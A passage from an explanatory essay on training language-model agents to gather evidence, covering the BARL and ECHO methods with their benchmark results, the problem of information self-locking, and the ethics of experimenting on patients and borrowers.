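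$$w_i \;\propto\; p_i(s_t) \prod_{t' < t} e^{-\beta\,|r_{t'} - r_{i,t'}|}$$

where $p_i(s_t)$ is the probability the model currently gives to answer $i$, $r_{t'}$ is the reward observed at an earlier step, and $r_{i,t'}$ is the reward that step would have earned if answer $i$ were correct. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily a mismatch counts. The value of a step is its average value across the hypotheses, using these weights. Training therefore favours abandoning an answer that has predicted the rewards badly.

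Zhang and colleagues first tried this on a toy task with three symbols, 0, 1 and 2. The model had to produce the right symbol three times in a row within 29 steps. The right symbol was 0 or 1 in training and 2 in the test. With ordinary training, the model memorized the two training solutions and failed the test. With BARL, it learned to try one triplet after another, and it did best when the researchers limited the hypotheses to 000, 111 and 222. Since 222 never earned a reward in training, the researchers had to add that hypothesis themselves.

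The gains on mathematical problems were modest. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks. Like BARL, the middle method adds a reward for steps that make the correct answer more probable.

| Model | GRPO | With step rewards | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 58.4% | 59.6% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.5% | 64.5% | 65.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.9% | 58.7% | 59.3% |

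For the two Qwen models, step rewards alone account for more than half of BARL's improvement over GRPO, and the Bayesian weighting adds 0.6 or 0.7 of a point. The saving in tokens was more impressive, with BARL using up to 50% fewer than GRPO. More frequent backtracking did not indicate a better model, since the smallest model backtracked more before training, when it was much less accurate.

A model that reconsiders a proof is working out what follows from a problem it already has in full, not collecting evidence as Jill does.

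### ECHO: rewarding useful questions

Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *ECHO*, study agents that gather evidence by asking questions. They prove that ignoring the answers can make success very unlikely. In their example, an agent must uncover a string of $d$ random bits. Choosing 0 on the first turn reveals the first bit. After that, each turn reveals the next bit only if the agent chooses the bit it has just seen. An agent that uses what it has learned always succeeds. An agent whose choices depend only on the turn number has to guess on every turn after the first, so its probability of success is at most $2^{1-d}$, or 1 in 512 for ten bits.

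This is a weak baseline, since a language model normally has all the earlier answers in its prompt. The result shows that an agent must use the answers, but it doesn't show that ordinary training fails to teach this. A second part of the theorem is more relevant to training. A successful game can include wasted questions, so its total return doesn't show which questions were useful, and GRPO gives every turn the same credit.

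ECHO gives each question its own credit. In the researchers' Clue Selector Game, a model has ten turns to identify a secret number by asking about properties such as whether it is even. If $C_t$ is the set of numbers still possible at turn $t$, the main reward for a question is the share it eliminates:

$$r_t = \frac{|C_t| - |C_{t+1}|}{|C_t|}$$

Training then compares this with the rewards from other attempts on the same turn. The GRPO version used the same rewards but summed them over the whole game.

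| Model | Secrets found | New questions that eliminated nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 8.0% | 38.6% |
| Same model with GRPO | 14.7% | 39.2% |
| Same model with ECHO | 45.3% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, not trained on the game | 43.1% | 25.4% |

GRPO and ECHO differed only in how they assigned credit, so the gap between them is good evidence that credit assignment matters. Making GPT-4o write out its reasoning did not help, since it found about 25% of the secrets either way. In a second game, a builder had to work out a hidden structure from three partners' descriptions. A larger Qwen model trained with ECHO completed more structures than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 5.

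ECHO mostly rewards information for its own sake, whereas in a Bayes-adaptive process information is valuable only if it improves later choices. The two nearly coincide in a guessing game, because every eliminated number brings the agent closer to the secret number. They can differ in Jill's clinic, where a program rewarded for reducing uncertainty would order the 70% test, putting the patient through discomfort without changing any later choice. Nath and colleagues warn that their models might ask people too many questions, and that the agent's belief would be much harder to calculate in medical diagnosis.

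### Whether ordinary training is enough

Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent no incentive to inquire. This is true of a policy that responds only to its current state and can memorize the answer to every training problem, but not in general of one that receives its own history and trains on varied tasks. Mikulik and colleagues' agents, which had a memory but no special reward for exploring, came close to Bayes-optimal behaviour.

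Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether agents trained only to maximize reward, with no bonus for exploring, would seek information. The agents did so only when two conditions were both met: they had a memory, and past experience in an environment could inform later choices.

Jill's program could learn to use the test in the same way, because testing and then prescribing accordingly returns 95, but training may not teach it to. Suppose the program has already learned to prescribe B. If it orders the test and still prescribes B, it gets 75 instead of 80, so training makes it order the test less often. If it prescribes the matching drug with probability $q$ and B otherwise, testing returns $75 + 20q$, which exceeds 80 only when $q$ is above 25%. Until then, the program orders fewer and fewer tests and has fewer chances to learn what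 the results mean.

*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) reports a similar trap in language models trained only on final outcomes. The models drift towards actions that reveal little, and they don't reliably use the evidence they do get. Norman (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, finds that agents trained on total reward get stuck without exploring when exploring means giving up early reward. Norman instead trains one policy only to explore and another only to exploit. So ordinary training can fail to teach an agent to gather evidence even when doing so would increase its expected return, and methods like ECHO are most useful in those cases.

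### Who pays for learning

The patient who bears the burden of Jill's test also gets the benefit, whereas the first patient given drug F loses 10 on average so that nine others can gain. Expectable consequentialism still recommends the trial because the total is higher. On this view, the first patient's consent matters only if it affects how good the outcomes are, though many people would want to ask the patient first.

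Card and Smith see some appeal in the idea that people have a moral duty to improve their understanding instead of just acting on what they already know. But they ask who gets to decide how to balance present harms against future benefits. For example, a bank could approve some loans at random to learn who repays. The bank would keep that knowledge, while borrowers who can't afford the loans could suffer severely.

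Card and Smith regard clinical trials as a special case because people broadly agree on the aims of medicine, results from some patients are likely to apply to others, and established safeguards protect participants. Much less of this is true of lending. Reinforcement learning also generally needs a stable environment, a short list of actions, a clear reward and a lot of data, and Card and Smith expect most areas of social policy to offer none of these.

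Whether results carry over to later cases affects the consequences of an experiment as well as its fairness. Drug F was worth trying because the first result showed for certain what the drug would do for the other nine patients. If it had been no guide to their results, the first patient would have lost 10 on average and nobody would have gained. Similarly, a bank that lends at random just before the economy changes may learn little about the next applicants from its borrowers' defaults.
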